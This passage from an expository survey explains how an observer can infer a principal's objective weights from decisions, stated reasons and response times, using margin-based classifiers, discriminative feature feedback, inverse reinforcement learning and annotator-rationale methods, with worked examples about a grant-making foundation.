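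The same reason can be much less informative when given for another proposal. If the foundation had said that benefit counted more than speed for A, the observer could conclude only that 8w₁ > 4w₂, which the rival weights easily satisfy. The reason given for G is informative because benefit contributed more than speed even though G scored higher on speed.

### Scarce, correlated and plentiful decisions

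With only six decisions, the stated reason ruled out the rival weights without more data. Another decision or a comparison could also have ruled them out, but the reason is useful if decisions are slow or expensive to obtain.

Waiting for more decisions doesn't help if two objectives never vary separately. In the earlier case where speed and low cost always have equal scores, decisions cannot show how the two objectives share their combined weight of 0.5, but stated reasons can. Take a proposal with scores (5, 9, 9). Benefit contributes 2.5 and speed 2.7, so the foundation can truthfully say that speed counted more than benefit, which means the weight on speed is above 0.278. For a proposal with scores (5, 8, 8), benefit contributes 2.5 and speed 2.4. The foundation can now truthfully say that benefit counted more, which means the weight on speed is below 0.3125. Together, the two reasons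 place the weight on speed between 0.278 and 0.3125.

This works only if the foundation compares speed with benefit separately from low cost. If it always wrote that a project was "quick and cheap", the observer would learn nothing new. Repeated statements that speed counted more than low cost would not help much either. The two scores are always equal, so each statement implies only that w₂ > w₃, not by how much.

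Reasons become redundant when the observer has seen many varied decisions by a principal who uses a weighted sum. A reason cannot remove more uncertainty about the weights than the observer still has. Someone who knows the foundation's weights to within 0.01 can work out which objective contributed most to almost any proposal, and learns very little from being told. A surprising reason would still be worth attention, because the principal might have an objective missing from the model.

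### Learning from a distinguishing feature

Learning theorists have studied how many mistakes a learner could avoid if a teacher explained each correction. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the protocol with an example. The learner sees a seahorse and predicts that it is a mammal, citing a horse as a similar animal it has seen before. The teacher replies that a seahorse is a fish and names a feature that distinguishes it from the horse, namely that it lives in water. If the prediction is right, the teacher gives no explanation.

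The protocol assumes that the cases fall into m groups, which the learner can't see. All cases in a group have the same label, and several groups may share a label. For any two groups with different labels, there is a single yes-or-no feature that separates them. The teacher must name a feature that holds for every case in the new case's group and for none in the cited case's group. The feature doesn't have to separate all fish from all mammals, so the teacher can name "lives in water" even though whales live in water too.

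The learner builds a list of rules from these features. If no rule fits a new case, it predicts the label of the first case it saw. If that prediction is wrong, it adds a rule consisting of the feature the teacher named. If an existing rule fits but gives the wrong label, the learner narrows that rule by requiring the named feature to be absent.

The foundation's six proposals illustrate this. The learner starts with D, a rejection, and then sees G. It predicts a rejection and cites D. The foundation corrects it and points out that G scores at least 5 on speed, which gives the learner its first rule. Under this rule, it correctly predicts that the foundation will accept B and C. A scores only 4 on speed, so the learner wrongly predicts a rejection, and the foundation points out that A scores at least 7 on benefit. With this second rule, the learner also gets E right, so it makes two mistakes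 in total.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the learner makes at most m² mistakes, however many cases it sees. Each mistake adds one condition to the list, and the list has at most one rule for each of the m groups. No rule has more than m conditions, because each time the learner narrows a rule it permanently excludes at least one other group. If the teacher uses only q different features, the bound falls to qm. In the worst case the learner makes at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 mistakes, so with ten groups the worst case is between 36 and 100 mistakes.

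The bound does not depend on how many features the teacher could have named, which may be infinite. Reasons can also make the computation easier. A variant of the algorithm learns rules of the form "all of these conditions, or all of those", which are intractable to learn from labels alone in the standard setting. For a rule with m alternatives of k conditions each, it makes at most m(k + 1) mistakes.

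In a demonstration on 101 animals with 21 features and seven labels, one run of the main algorithm made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. A program supplied the reasons by randomly picking a feature on which the two animals differed, so the run doesn't show how well people explain their decisions.

These bounds apply to wrong predictions, not to errors in the weights. The two rules learned from the foundation fit all six decisions, but they would also accept a proposal with scores (0, 5, 0), which is worth only 1.5 to the foundation. In a weighted sum, a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. Reproducing that with yes-or-no conditions may take a great many groups, and the bound grows with the square of the number of groups.

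### When the teacher's reasons contain errors

The original protocol requires a perfect teacher. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) allows k exceptions, which break the pattern and for which the teacher's feature may mislead. A platypus might be one in the animal example. Giving each exception its own group may force other groups to be split to keep the single-feature property. Dasgupta and Sabato construct a case where one group becomes at least d + 1 groups, where d is the number of available features. They also prove that, with m groups, any learner must make on the order of m² mistakes in the worst case. Separate groups for exceptions therefore remove the protocol's main advantage, which is that the number of mistakes doesn't depend on the number of features.

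Their own algorithm waits until enough cases support a condition before adding it, and deletes rules that look corrupted. With ten groups and five exceptions, all of which might point to the same misleading feature, its bound is 915 mistakes. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) reduces this to 140 with a simpler method. With m groups, a rule that no exception has affected can never have more than m − 1 conditions, so the learner deletes any rule that reaches m. With k exceptions, the general bound is m(m − 1) + mk mistakes, so each exception may add up to m mistakes.

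If every group has its own label, Sabato bounds the expected number of mistakes by 2m(m − 1) + 6k. Each exception then adds a constant number of mistakes to the bound, because the learner can use the correct label to identify which rule needs repair. An accept-or-reject problem has only two labels, so it could have only two groups under this condition.

Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, drop the assumption about groups. They describe a teacher by two functions, one that labels each case and one that gives the distinguishing feature for each pair of cases with different labels. For any class of possible teachers, they define a dimension d that equals the smallest limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee.

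Two results from Bar Oz and colleagues correspond closely to the information test. In one construction, the teacher always explains a new case by citing a feature that only this case has, which amounts to "because it is this one". The learner could have produced that explanation without the teacher. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that the best possible mistake bound with such explanations is the same as with labels alone.

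At the other extreme is an application form with infinitely many yes-or-no boxes, where a single box determines the decision and the learner doesn't know which. A learner that sees only decisions may keep making mistakes forever, because any finite record is consistent with infinitely many boxes. A learner that also receives reasons can identify the box after one mistake. It predicts "reject" every time and cites a blank form. When it is wrong, the only feature the teacher may name is the deciding box.

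Errors can lead a learner to make many more mistakes in this more general setting. If at most k rounds contain an exception, a learner can restart its procedure whenever it has made more mistakes than it could with a perfect teacher, which limits its total mistakes to (k + 1)d + k. With d = 10 and k = 5, that is 65. Bar Oz and colleagues show that for some classes of teachers no learner can do much better. In their example, the reasons work like fragments of a shared password, where d fragments together reveal the whole rule but d − 1 reveal nothing. A learner that keeps citing a mislabelled case collects useless fragments and can't discover this until it has made d mistakes. When reasons can be wrong, their usefulness therefore depends on whether each is informative by itself.

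Giving reasons also takes effort. One referee's main concern about *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), in the reviews that NIPS published, was that the method seems to shift all the work of building the model to the teacher. The final rules do consist entirely of features that the teacher named. But any information beyond the decision has to come from the principal somehow, so the practical question is whether giving a reason takes the principal less effort than making the extra decisions it replaces.

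### Learning from what the principal leaves out

Peng and colleagues, whose mushroom-gathering example appeared earlier, measured that effort, and their method also gets more information from each reason. The system asks a person to choose between two options and describe which features mattered. It treats the unmentioned features as irrelevant to the choice, so it creates new comparisons by swapping their values between the two options and keeping the original choice. If the person mentions one of six features, a single answer can yield 31 additional comparisons.

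In one example, each option has two features. Someone prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) and says the first feature decided the choice. The system then adds a comparison in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1), keeping the named feature the same and varying the rest. A contrast example, which margin-based classifiers use, instead removes the named feature.

A principal may leave a feature out of its stated reason only because that feature mattered less. Suppose the foundation prefers A, with scores (8, 4, 2), to G, with scores (6, 7, 1), and mentions only benefit. Swapping the scores for low cost produces (8, 4, 1) and (6, 7, 2), and the system records that the foundation prefers the first. Under the true weights, however, the first scores 5.4 and the second 5.5. The other two possible swaps, of speed alone and of both objectives, give correct comparisons. One of the three invented comparisons is therefore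 false, although the foundation said nothing untrue. The method is safest when most features have no weight.

Peng and colleagues limit the risk by giving unmentioned features only the values that appear in the pair being compared. Using every possible value would assume that those features never matter to this person. They also ask about individual features, such as whether the person prefers the colour of mushroom A or B. Their reward model learns from both these answers and the overall choices, and the version that worked best weighted the two equally.

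They first tested the method with simulated users who answered perfectly. Each mushroom had six features with three possible values, and the reward was a weighted sum in which one, three or all six features counted. They generated two reward functions of each type, trained every model five times, and measured the probability that the learned reward assigned to the truly best mushroom. For a given number of examples, adding either feature questions or descriptions to the choices made the learned rewards more accurate, and adding both worked best. The gain was largest with few examples and when few features mattered, as one would expect if reasons mainly reduce the number of examples needed. They report the results as learning curves and give no single figure for how many comparisons a description replaces.

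A second test used real people's written descriptions of their flight preferences. GPT-4 turned each description into a list of which of eight features mattered. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again learned faster than a method that used only choices, even though some descriptions were messy, such as "more stops good, but long length of stops bad".

In their user study, Peng and colleagues divided 36 people into three groups of 12. One group only chose between mushrooms, another also answered the feature questions, and the third did both and described what mattered. Everyone answered 30 queries, five for each of six reward functions. Models trained on the third group's answers were the most accurate, especially when few features mattered.

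The researchers gave participants reward functions to use in place of their own preferences and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score. The participants' descriptions therefore depended on the weights by design. The study shows that people can report a rule they have been given, but leaves open whether they could report weights they have never written down.

The findings on effort are encouraging but odd. Compared with people who only made choices, those who also answered feature questions found it harder to describe their preferences (p = 0.02), differed on frustration (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03). The group that did both tasks and also wrote descriptions did not differ significantly from the choice-only group on any of these measures (p = 0.43, 0.19 and 0.41). Peng and colleagues suggest that describing the important features feels more natural than giving feedback on every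 one, but this group had to do both. With 12 people in each group, the pattern could be due to chance, and the study could easily have missed a real difference in effort.

### Response time

The time a principal takes to choose may add information to the choice, even when they state no reason. People tend to take longer over options they value almost equally, so a quick answer suggests a strong preference. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) shows how to estimate weights from choices and response times together.

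Their main application is the drift diffusion model, in which evidence for the two options builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary b on one side or the other. The average rate is the difference between the options' weighted sums, v = w·(x − x′). This gives

P(choose x) = σ(2bv) and average time = (b / v) tanh(bv)

where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1. The choice probability is the same logistic formula as before. Now record a choice of x as 1 and a choice of x′ as −1. The average choice divided by the average time is exactly v/b, so the two kinds of data together give the weighted difference up to scale.

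Deliberation time adds information beyond the choice itself, because its distribution for a given pair and a given choice still depends on the weights. Suppose b is 2 and the foundation is choosing between A and B. Under the true weights, their totals are equal and the choice takes 4 units of time on average. Under the rival weights, B leads by 0.96 and the average falls to about 2. A long deliberation therefore favours the true weights, whichever proposal the foundation picks.

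But response time depends on the weights only through the size of that difference. The true weights put A ahead of G by 0.3 and the rival weights put G ahead of A by 0.3, so both predict the same response time and only the choice can distinguish them. The foundation's statement that benefit counted more than speed identifies the objective responsible, which no single response time can do.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on existing data from 100 people who chose between a sum of money now and ten dollars later. They trained a separate model for each person on 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The average error was 7.54% with choices alone and 6.27% with choices and response times, or about one fewer wrong prediction for every two people. The estimated weights changed more consistently, with the response-time model implying more patience for almost 90% of the participants.

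Echenique and colleagues consider the new estimates more credible because the estimates predict behaviour better. That is reasonable, but nobody knows the true weights of the people studied, and wrong weights can also predict well.

Response times require no extra effort from the principal where software already records them, though they would mean little for a committee that meets once a month. Like choices, they can fail to identify the weights. Echenique and colleagues prove that their method has a unique solution if any other weights would imply a different ratio of choice to time for at least some of the pairs on offer. That condition fails when speed and low cost always have equal scores, because the foundation would deliberate for just as long however it divided the weight between them.

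## How does a margin-based classifier use decisions and reasons?

Many sets of weights usually fit a principal's decisions, so an observer who needs a single estimate must choose among them. The support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, picks the boundary between accepted and rejected options with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest option on either side. The observer can add a stated reason to the same calculation as an extra constraint on the weights.

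### The largest-margin boundary

Label each acceptance y = 1 and each rejection y = −1. Write b for the threshold with its sign reversed, so that b = −τ and the principal accepts when w·x + b ≥ 0. If some boundary separates all the acceptances from all the rejections, the hard-margin SVM finds the w and b that

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every decision i

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). Every accepted option must have w·x + b of at least 1, and every rejected option −1 or less. The nearest options then lie at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the smallest w gives the widest margin. These nearest options are the support vectors, and they alone determine the answer. The observer could delete all the other decisions without changing it.

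If the principal really does use a weighted sum, w is an estimate of the weights and −b an estimate of the threshold. Consider a small fund that scores proposals only on benefit and speed, gives them equal weights of (0.5, 0.5) and accepts at 5. It accepts a proposal with scores (6, 6), which totals 6, and rejects one with scores (4, 2), which totals 3. With a single option on each side, the widest gap runs straight from one to the other, so w is proportional to (6, 6) − (4, 2) = (2, 4). Setting w·x + b to exactly 1 and −1 for the two proposals gives

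w = (0.2, 0.4), b = −2.6

Dividing by 0.6 makes the weights add up to 1 and gives weights of (1/3, 2/3) and a threshold of 4.33. The estimate gives speed twice the weight of benefit, although the fund weights them equally. It would wrongly reject a proposal with scores (10, 1), which the fund accepts at 5.5, and wrongly accept one with scores (2, 7), which the fund rejects at 4.5.

The fund's decisions don't show a preference for speed. The accepted proposal beats the rejected one on both objectives, so any non-negative weights fit the two decisions with a suitable threshold. The estimate favours speed only because the two proposals happened to differ by 4 points on speed and 2 on benefit. If the fund had rejected (2, 4), which also has a weighted total of 3, the SVM would have estimated (2/3, 1/3), and if it had rejected (3, 3), the estimate would have been correct.

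Close calls make the estimate depend less on which cases came up. Suppose the fund also accepts (9, 2) and (2, 9), which each have a weighted total of 5.5, and rejects (1, 8) and (8, 1), which each have a weighted total of 4.5. The SVM now gives w = (1, 1) and b = −10, which means equal weights and a threshold of 5. The original two proposals no longer affect the result, because all four new ones lie closer to the boundary. The estimate is exactly right only because the new proposals are symmetrical, but any set of close calls this varied would leave the boundary little room to tilt.

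Real principals make mistakes, and then there may be no boundary that separates the decisions. The soft-margin SVM therefore gives each decision a slack variable ξᵢ, which measures how far it falls short of its constraint:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

If a decision's slack is above 1, the estimated rule gets that decision wrong. The number C sets how heavily slack is penalized. A large C makes the SVM fit nearly every decision, while a small C lets it fit some of them poorly to get a wider margin.

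### Scales, signs and rare rejections

Changing the units of an objective changes the SVM's estimate, even after the observer converts the weights back. Suppose the fund had scored speed from 0 to 100. The two proposals become (6, 60) and (4, 20), which differ almost entirely in speed. Converted back to the original scale, the estimated weights are about (0.005, 0.995). The estimate changes because the margin is a distance, and distances depend on units. The consistent set stays the same because it depends only on which weights reproduce the decisions. Analysts usually put all the objectives on a common range or give them a common spread before they fit an SVM. This prevents accidental distortions like this one, but the estimate still depends on the scale they choose.

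An SVM can also give an objective a negative weight. For the larger foundation's six decisions on proposals A to G, the hard-margin solution is w = (0.3125, 0.75, −0.3125), with benefit first, speed second and low cost third. Taken literally, these weights mean that the foundation prefers expensive projects. The boundary is the one furthest from the support vectors, A, C and D. An observer who knows that nobody objects to a low price can require that no weight be negative. After rescaling, the estimate is then (0.45, 0.55, 0), while the true weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The largest estimated weight is still on speed, so an optimiser with 10 points to allocate would still put them all on speed.

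The soft-margin version can get rare rejections wrong because it penalizes slack equally on every decision. Suppose the small fund has accepted many proposals with scores (6, 6) and rejected only one, with scores (4, 2). With C = 0.02, the optimal solution fits all the acceptances but wrongly accepts the rejected proposal. The usual remedy is to penalize slack more heavily on the rarer decision. Here, a penalty weight of 0.1 or more on the rejection restores the hard-margin solution.

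### Logistic regression on the same decisions

Logistic regression has no margin in its formula, but it can end up with the same relative weights as the SVM if a boundary separates the decisions perfectly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for logistic regression fitted by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. On separable data, larger weights always fit a little better, so the error never reaches its minimum and the weights grow without limit. The direction of the weights still converges to that of the hard-margin SVM.

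Their explanation is that each case's influence shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary, measured in units of the model's score. As the weights grow, the cases nearest the boundary come to dominate the others and determine the weights' direction, as the support vectors do in an SVM. The growing weights describe a principal who applies the rule with perfect consistency.

The direction of the weights converges very slowly. After t steps, the error that the program minimises is of order 1/t, but the error in the direction is typically of order 1/log t, so halving the error in the direction requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes the weights growing in the later stages of training while their direction slowly turns. An analyst who stops early may have a model that predicts every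 decision but whose weights have not yet settled. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive fitting methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, lead to different solutions.

Their theorem covers rules without a threshold, and the usual way of adding one changes the result. Analysts often append a constant score of 1 to every option and use its weight as b. Gradient descent then finds the largest margin in this extended space, which means minimising ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖². For the fund's original two decisions, the direction converges to that of w ≈ (−0.56, 0.78) and b ≈ −0.32. Benefit now has a negative weight, although the fund accepted the proposal with the higher benefit score. Subtracting the average scores, (5, 4), from both proposals before fitting restores the SVM's direction.

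If the decisions contain logistic noise, no boundary will separate them perfectly once there are enough, and logistic regression then has a finite solution. Logistic regression is also better suited than the soft-margin SVM to estimating the weights, because its estimates converge on the true ones as varied decisions accumulate. The SVM has no comparable guarantee under that model. With only a few decisions per person, however, the SVM's penalty on large weights can be an advantage.

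### Margins in conjoint analysis and inverse reinforcement learning

Market researchers use conjoint analysis to estimate how much consumers value each feature of a product, based on how they rate or choose between product descriptions. Evgeniou, Boussios and Zacharia brought SVMs to this problem in 2005 with *Generalized Robust Conjoint Estimation*. In simulations, their method handled noise significantly better than standard logistic regression and the recently developed polyhedral methods.

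Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser describe the SVM version for choices in *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis*. If a person chooses x over x′, the method looks for weights with w·(x − x′) ≥ 1 and penalises any shortfall. The threshold cancels out, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. The analyst decides how heavily to penalise large weights by leaving out one answer at a time, predicting it from the rest, and keeping the setting that predicts best.

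Toubia and colleagues also describe the SVM solution geometrically. The weights that satisfy every constraint form a region with flat sides, and the solution is the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside. This picture is exact only if the differences x − x′ all have the same length. Polyhedral methods use a different centre of a similar region, in which the weights must also be non-negative. Both methods give the observer a central point in the region, but the true weights may not be near it.

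Toubia and colleagues point out that if the weights had to add up to a constant, increasing the penalty enough would make them all equal. They add that equal weights often predict consumers' choices well when the answers are noisy. But if a principal cares overwhelmingly about one objective, the same penalty would move the estimate away from the true weights.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the idea to behaviour that unfolds over many steps, such as driving. The observer tries to infer the reward function behind an expert's actions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviours are equally good. They therefore preferred rewards that make the expert's actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin,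 and *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* accordingly lists their paper among the maximum-margin methods.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the connection to SVMs explicit. They say they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it summarises each way of behaving by the average amount of each feature accumulated. The method then repeats two steps.

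1. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every candidate found so far by the widest margin. This is an SVM problem in which the expert has the label 1 and the candidates have the label −1.
2. Find the behaviour that scores highest under those weights, and add it to the candidates.

The process stops once the margin is at most a small number ε. At least one candidate then performs within ε of the expert, whatever the true weights are. Mixing the candidates in the right proportions also gives a single way of behaving that accumulates nearly the same amount of each feature as the expert, so the two score about equally under any weights.

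The guarantee therefore doesn't require the right weights, and Abbeel and Ng warn that their method may not recover them. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the SVM in this method as a classifier that distinguishes the expert's behavior from the learner's attempts so far.

### Turning a reason into a constraint

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) showed how an SVM can learn from reasons as well as decisions. Annotators labelled film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the words that supported the label. For each highlight, Zaidan and colleagues made a contrast example, a copy of the review without those words. A classifier that has learned the right weights should be less confident about the copy than about the original.

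Let x be the original, v the contrast example and y the decision. The original should score higher than the copy in the direction of the decision, by at least some amount μ:

y(w·x + b) − y(w·v + b) ≥ μ

The threshold term b cancels, which leaves y w·(x − v) ≥ μ. People's highlights are imperfect, so Zaidan and colleagues add slack:

y w·(x − v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ), with ξ ≥ 0

Dividing both sides by μ gives

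y w·((x − v)/μ) ≥ 1 − ξ

This has the same form as the soft-margin constraint on an ordinary decision, but without b. The observer can therefore add (x − v)/μ to the data as an extra training example with label y and use standard SVM software. If a constant score of 1 represents the threshold in the ordinary examples, the extra examples need a 0 in its place. Slack on the reasons has its own penalty weight, C_contrast, which can be lower than C if the reasons are less reliable than the decisions.

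Suppose the small fund explains that it accepted (6, 6) for its benefit. The contrast example is (0, 6), and the constraint without slack is 6w₁ ≥ μ. With μ = 1, the weights don't change because the benefit weight of 0.2 already satisfies the constraint. With μ = 2, the SVM gives equal weights, w = (1/3, 1/3). With μ = 3, it gives (0.5, 0.25), so benefit has twice the weight of speed. The analyst's choice of μ therefore determines how much the same explanation changes the inferred weights. Zaidan and colleagues chose μ and the two slack penalties by testing which values best predicted held-out labels, which an observer with two decisions cannot do.

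Removing a feature is also harder to define for scores than for words. Suppose the fund rejected (4, 2) because it was slow. Setting speed to zero gives (4, 0), which is an even worse proposal. With y = −1, the constraint becomes −2w₂ ≥ μ, which forces the weight on speed to be negative. The observer should instead replace the low score with a typical one, such as 5. The contrast example is then (4, 5), and the constraint becomes 3w₂ ≥ μ, which correctly makes the weight positive. Zaidan and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with images. The crossing lines in a handwritten 8 distinguish it from a 0, but it isn't clear how to remove them without creating new features.

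A reason that compares two objectives avoids the choice of μ. Suppose the fund says of (6, 6) that benefit counted at least as much as speed. Removing benefit must then lower the total by at least as much as removing speed does, so 6w₁ ≥ 6w₂, or w₁ ≥ w₂. The smallest weights that satisfy this and both decisions are

w = (1/3, 1/3), b = −3

After rescaling, the weights are equal and the threshold is 4.5. One sentence was enough to correct the weights, but the threshold is still half a point too low.

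The estimated weights are exactly right only because the true weights lie on the boundary of what the reason allows. The SVM gave benefit too little weight without the reason, and adding the reason moves the estimate just far enough to make the reason true. A fund with weights of (0.7, 0.3) and the same threshold would have made the same two decisions and could truthfully have given the same reason. The observer would again have estimated equal weights, but wrongly.

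The larger foundation's decisions are a less convenient test. The foundation said that benefit counted more than speed for proposal G, which scored (6, 7, 1), and this implies 6w₁ ≥ 7w₂. Adding this constraint to the SVM gives w = (0.875, 0.75, 0.25). The table shows the estimates, rescaled to add up to 1, and what the foundation would get from an optimiser that spent 10 points according to each.

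| Information used | Benefit | Speed | Low cost | Value to the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six decisions | 0.42 | 1.00 | −0.42 | 3.0 |
| Six decisions, no negative weights | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Six decisions and the reason for G | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 5.0 |
| True weights | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 5.0 |

The estimate still gives speed too much weight, because it stops where benefit and speed contribute equally to G. But benefit now has the largest weight, and low cost has a positive weight without a separate constraint. The estimated threshold is about 5.07, close to the true 5.

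### When the reason is false

Suppose the small fund has made only its original two decisions and falsely claims that speed counted at least three times as much as benefit for (6, 6). If the observer treats this claim as certain, it adds the constraint w₂ ≥ 3w₁, and the estimate moves from (1/3, 2/3) to (1/4, 3/4). The observer can't detect the mistake from the decisions, because they fit any non-negative weights.

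Slack limits the damage from a false reason. The observer can write the constraint as w₂ − 3w₁ ≥ −ξ and penalize ξ, while still requiring the estimate to fit both decisions. The slack must be a separate term here because Zaidan and colleagues multiply it by μ, which is zero for a simple comparison, so their slack would vanish. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the estimate is about (0.29, 0.71), and the false reason has roughly half its full effect. Above a weight of about 0.02, it has its full effect. The observer must therefore decide how far to trust the reason before knowing whether it is true, and a low penalty weakens true reasons as well.

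More decisions protect the estimate better against a false reason, and varied close calls can override it. After the four close calls, no weights can satisfy both the decisions and the false reason. If the observer allows slack only on the reason, the estimate stays at equal weights however large the penalty on that slack, because any other weights that fit the decisions would increase both the size of w and the slack.

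### The film-review experiment

Zaidan and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 film reviews from before 2002, half positive and half negative. One of the researchers, who could see the correct labels, highlighted the reasons for them in 1,800 reviews, averaging between eight and nine passages per review. The other 200 reviews were the test set. The classifier's only input was which of 17,744 words and punctuation marks occurred in a review. For each highlighted passage, the researchers created one contrast example by deleting that passage from the review.

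With 1,600 training reviews, an ordinary SVM classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly, and the SVM with contrast examples classified 92.2%. The contrast examples removed about a third of the errors, or about seven reviews in a test set of 200, and the difference was statistically significant. These accuracies are now of historical interest as a measure of how well software can judge a review, but the comparison still shows how much reasons added when everything else stayed the same.

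The researchers also trained ordinary SVMs on reviews with parts removed. Deleting the highlighted passages made the classifier significantly worse, so the highlights covered much of the useful evidence. Training on the highlighted passages alone was worse still. Treating each passage as a separate training example helped somewhat, but the classifier still did worse than an ordinary SVM trained on the full reviews. The text outside the highlights evidently contained useful evidence too, which the contrast method can use because it keeps the full reviews.

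Highlighting half of the reviews improved accuracy almost as much as highlighting all of them. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy was 88.5% with no highlights, 91.7% with highlights in half the reviews and 92.2% with highlights in all of them. With 800 reviews, the figures were 86.9%, 89.2% and 89.3%. Keeping a random share of the highlights in every review worked about as well as keeping all the highlights in the same share of reviews.

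In a separate timing study, four people each labelled one set of 50 reviews without giving reasons and another set with reasons. Giving reasons roughly doubled the time per kilobyte of text for three of them and multiplied it by about four and a half for the fourth. Zaidan and colleagues think the extra time was usually modest because annotators have to find some reasons anyway to choose a label.

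These times allow a rough comparison at equal effort. If reasons double the time, highlighting and labelling 800 reviews takes as long as labelling 1,600. Accuracy was 89.3% with the 800 highlighted reviews and 88.5% with the 1,600 labelled ones, a small advantage for reasons. Highlighting only half of the 800 would take about three-quarters of that time and gave 89.2%. For someone as slow as the fourth annotator, labelling more reviews might be better. When there are several categories, Zaidan and colleagues suggest asking for reasons only in the rarer ones, where extra guidance helps most. The same approach might suit a funder that rejects very few proposals.

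The annotators often marked the same evidence. At least one other annotator marked at least part of 91% of the passages chosen by the annotator who highlighted least, and 76% of those chosen by the one who highlighted most. But in four cases, one annotator marked a passage as a reason for a positive label and another marked part of it as a reason for a negative one. In one of these passages, the reviewer called a film flawed but said it came together in the end.

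Zaidan and colleagues also sketch an alternative without contrast examples. The observer would choose the weights that make both the labels and the highlights most probable. This needs a model of how people highlight, including their limited patience, carelessness and tendency to mark some kinds of evidence more than others. The assumptions about how people produce reasons would then be explicit, whereas the contrast method leaves them implicit in μ and the slack penalty.

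### Residue examples and SVM+

Annotators don't mark everything that matters. Abedin, Ng and Khan (2011), in *Learning Cause Identifiers from Annotator Rationales*, therefore added residue examples, which keep only the highlighted passage and remove the rest. If r is the residue example for an accepted option x, the constraint is

w·x − w·r ≥ μ(1 − ξ)

The full text should score higher than the highlight alone because the rest of the text probably contains some evidence as well.

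Abedin and colleagues tried this on aviation incident reports, where the classifier had to identify which of 14 causes applied. They trained on 1,233 reports and tested on 1,000. They measured the F-score, which combines precision (the share of assigned causes that are correct) and recall (the share of true causes that the classifier finds). An ordinary SVM scored 42.2. Adding contrast examples raised the score only to 43.2, adding residue examples raised it to 49.0, and adding both raised it to 47.5.

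Adding residue examples doubled recall from 36.2% to 72.8% but lowered precision from 50.8% to 36.9%. The classifier assigned causes much more often, and a larger share of those assignments were wrong. This tradeoff may suit someone who wants to find every possible cause of an accident, but the gain is weak evidence that the classifier learned better weights.

With two objectives, the contrast and residue examples can even cancel out the information in the stated reason. If the small fund names benefit as its reason for accepting (6, 6), the contrast example requires 6w₁ ≥ μ and the residue example requires 6w₂ ≥ μ. If the fund names speed instead, the two constraints swap places, so the observer has the same pair. When μ and the slack penalty are the same for both kinds of example, the reason therefore adds nothing about which objective matters more. Texts with thousands of words don't have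 this exact symmetry, but this case shows that residue constraints work against contrast constraints by design.

Vapnik and Vashist proposed another use of extra information in 2009. Their SVM+ assumes that a teacher supplies something about each training case that will not be available for future cases, which they call privileged information. SVM+ uses it to predict how much slack each case needs. If x* is the privileged information about a case, the constraint becomes

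yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·xᵢ* + b*)

The expression in brackets replaces the slack ξᵢ and can't be negative. SVM+ learns w* and b* along with w and b. A remark such as "the committee was divided on this one" could indicate that a decision was close or unusual, and so reduce that decision's influence on the boundary. The remark needn't name an objective, and SVM+ wouldn't use it to infer that one objective outweighs another. Contrast examples are therefore better suited to reasons that name what mattered, and SVM+ is better suited to remarks about how difficult or doubtful a case was.

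### Accuracy and agreement with human reasons

Later studies with larger models found smaller gains in accuracy than the film-review experiment did. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two models to identify, from cancer pathology reports, which of 69 sites in the body a cancer had started in. They began with 87,252 reports, then added either 96,679 highlighted passages as separate examples or the same number of newly labelled reports.

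The simpler model's accuracy rose from 88.5% to 88.8% with the highlights and to 90.3% with the extra reports. The other model's rose from 90.0% to 90.4% and 90.8%, respectively. Metzner and colleagues conclude that annotators who want accuracy should label more reports. However, the comparison matches the number of examples but not the annotation time, and the average highlight contained about 14 words, compared with nearly 600 for the average report. The study also didn't use contrast examples. It added the highlights as separate short texts, which is closer to one of the weaker variants in the film-review experiment, although Metzner and colleagues kept the full reports in the training data.

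A model can also come to rely more on the evidence that people highlight without becoming more accurate. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) trained classifiers both to predict the label and to score the human highlights above random words from the same text. They varied the balance between these two aims to produce a range of models, and chose a good compromise by eye. They then used a separate program to estimate which words had influenced each prediction, and measured how well these words matched the human highlights.

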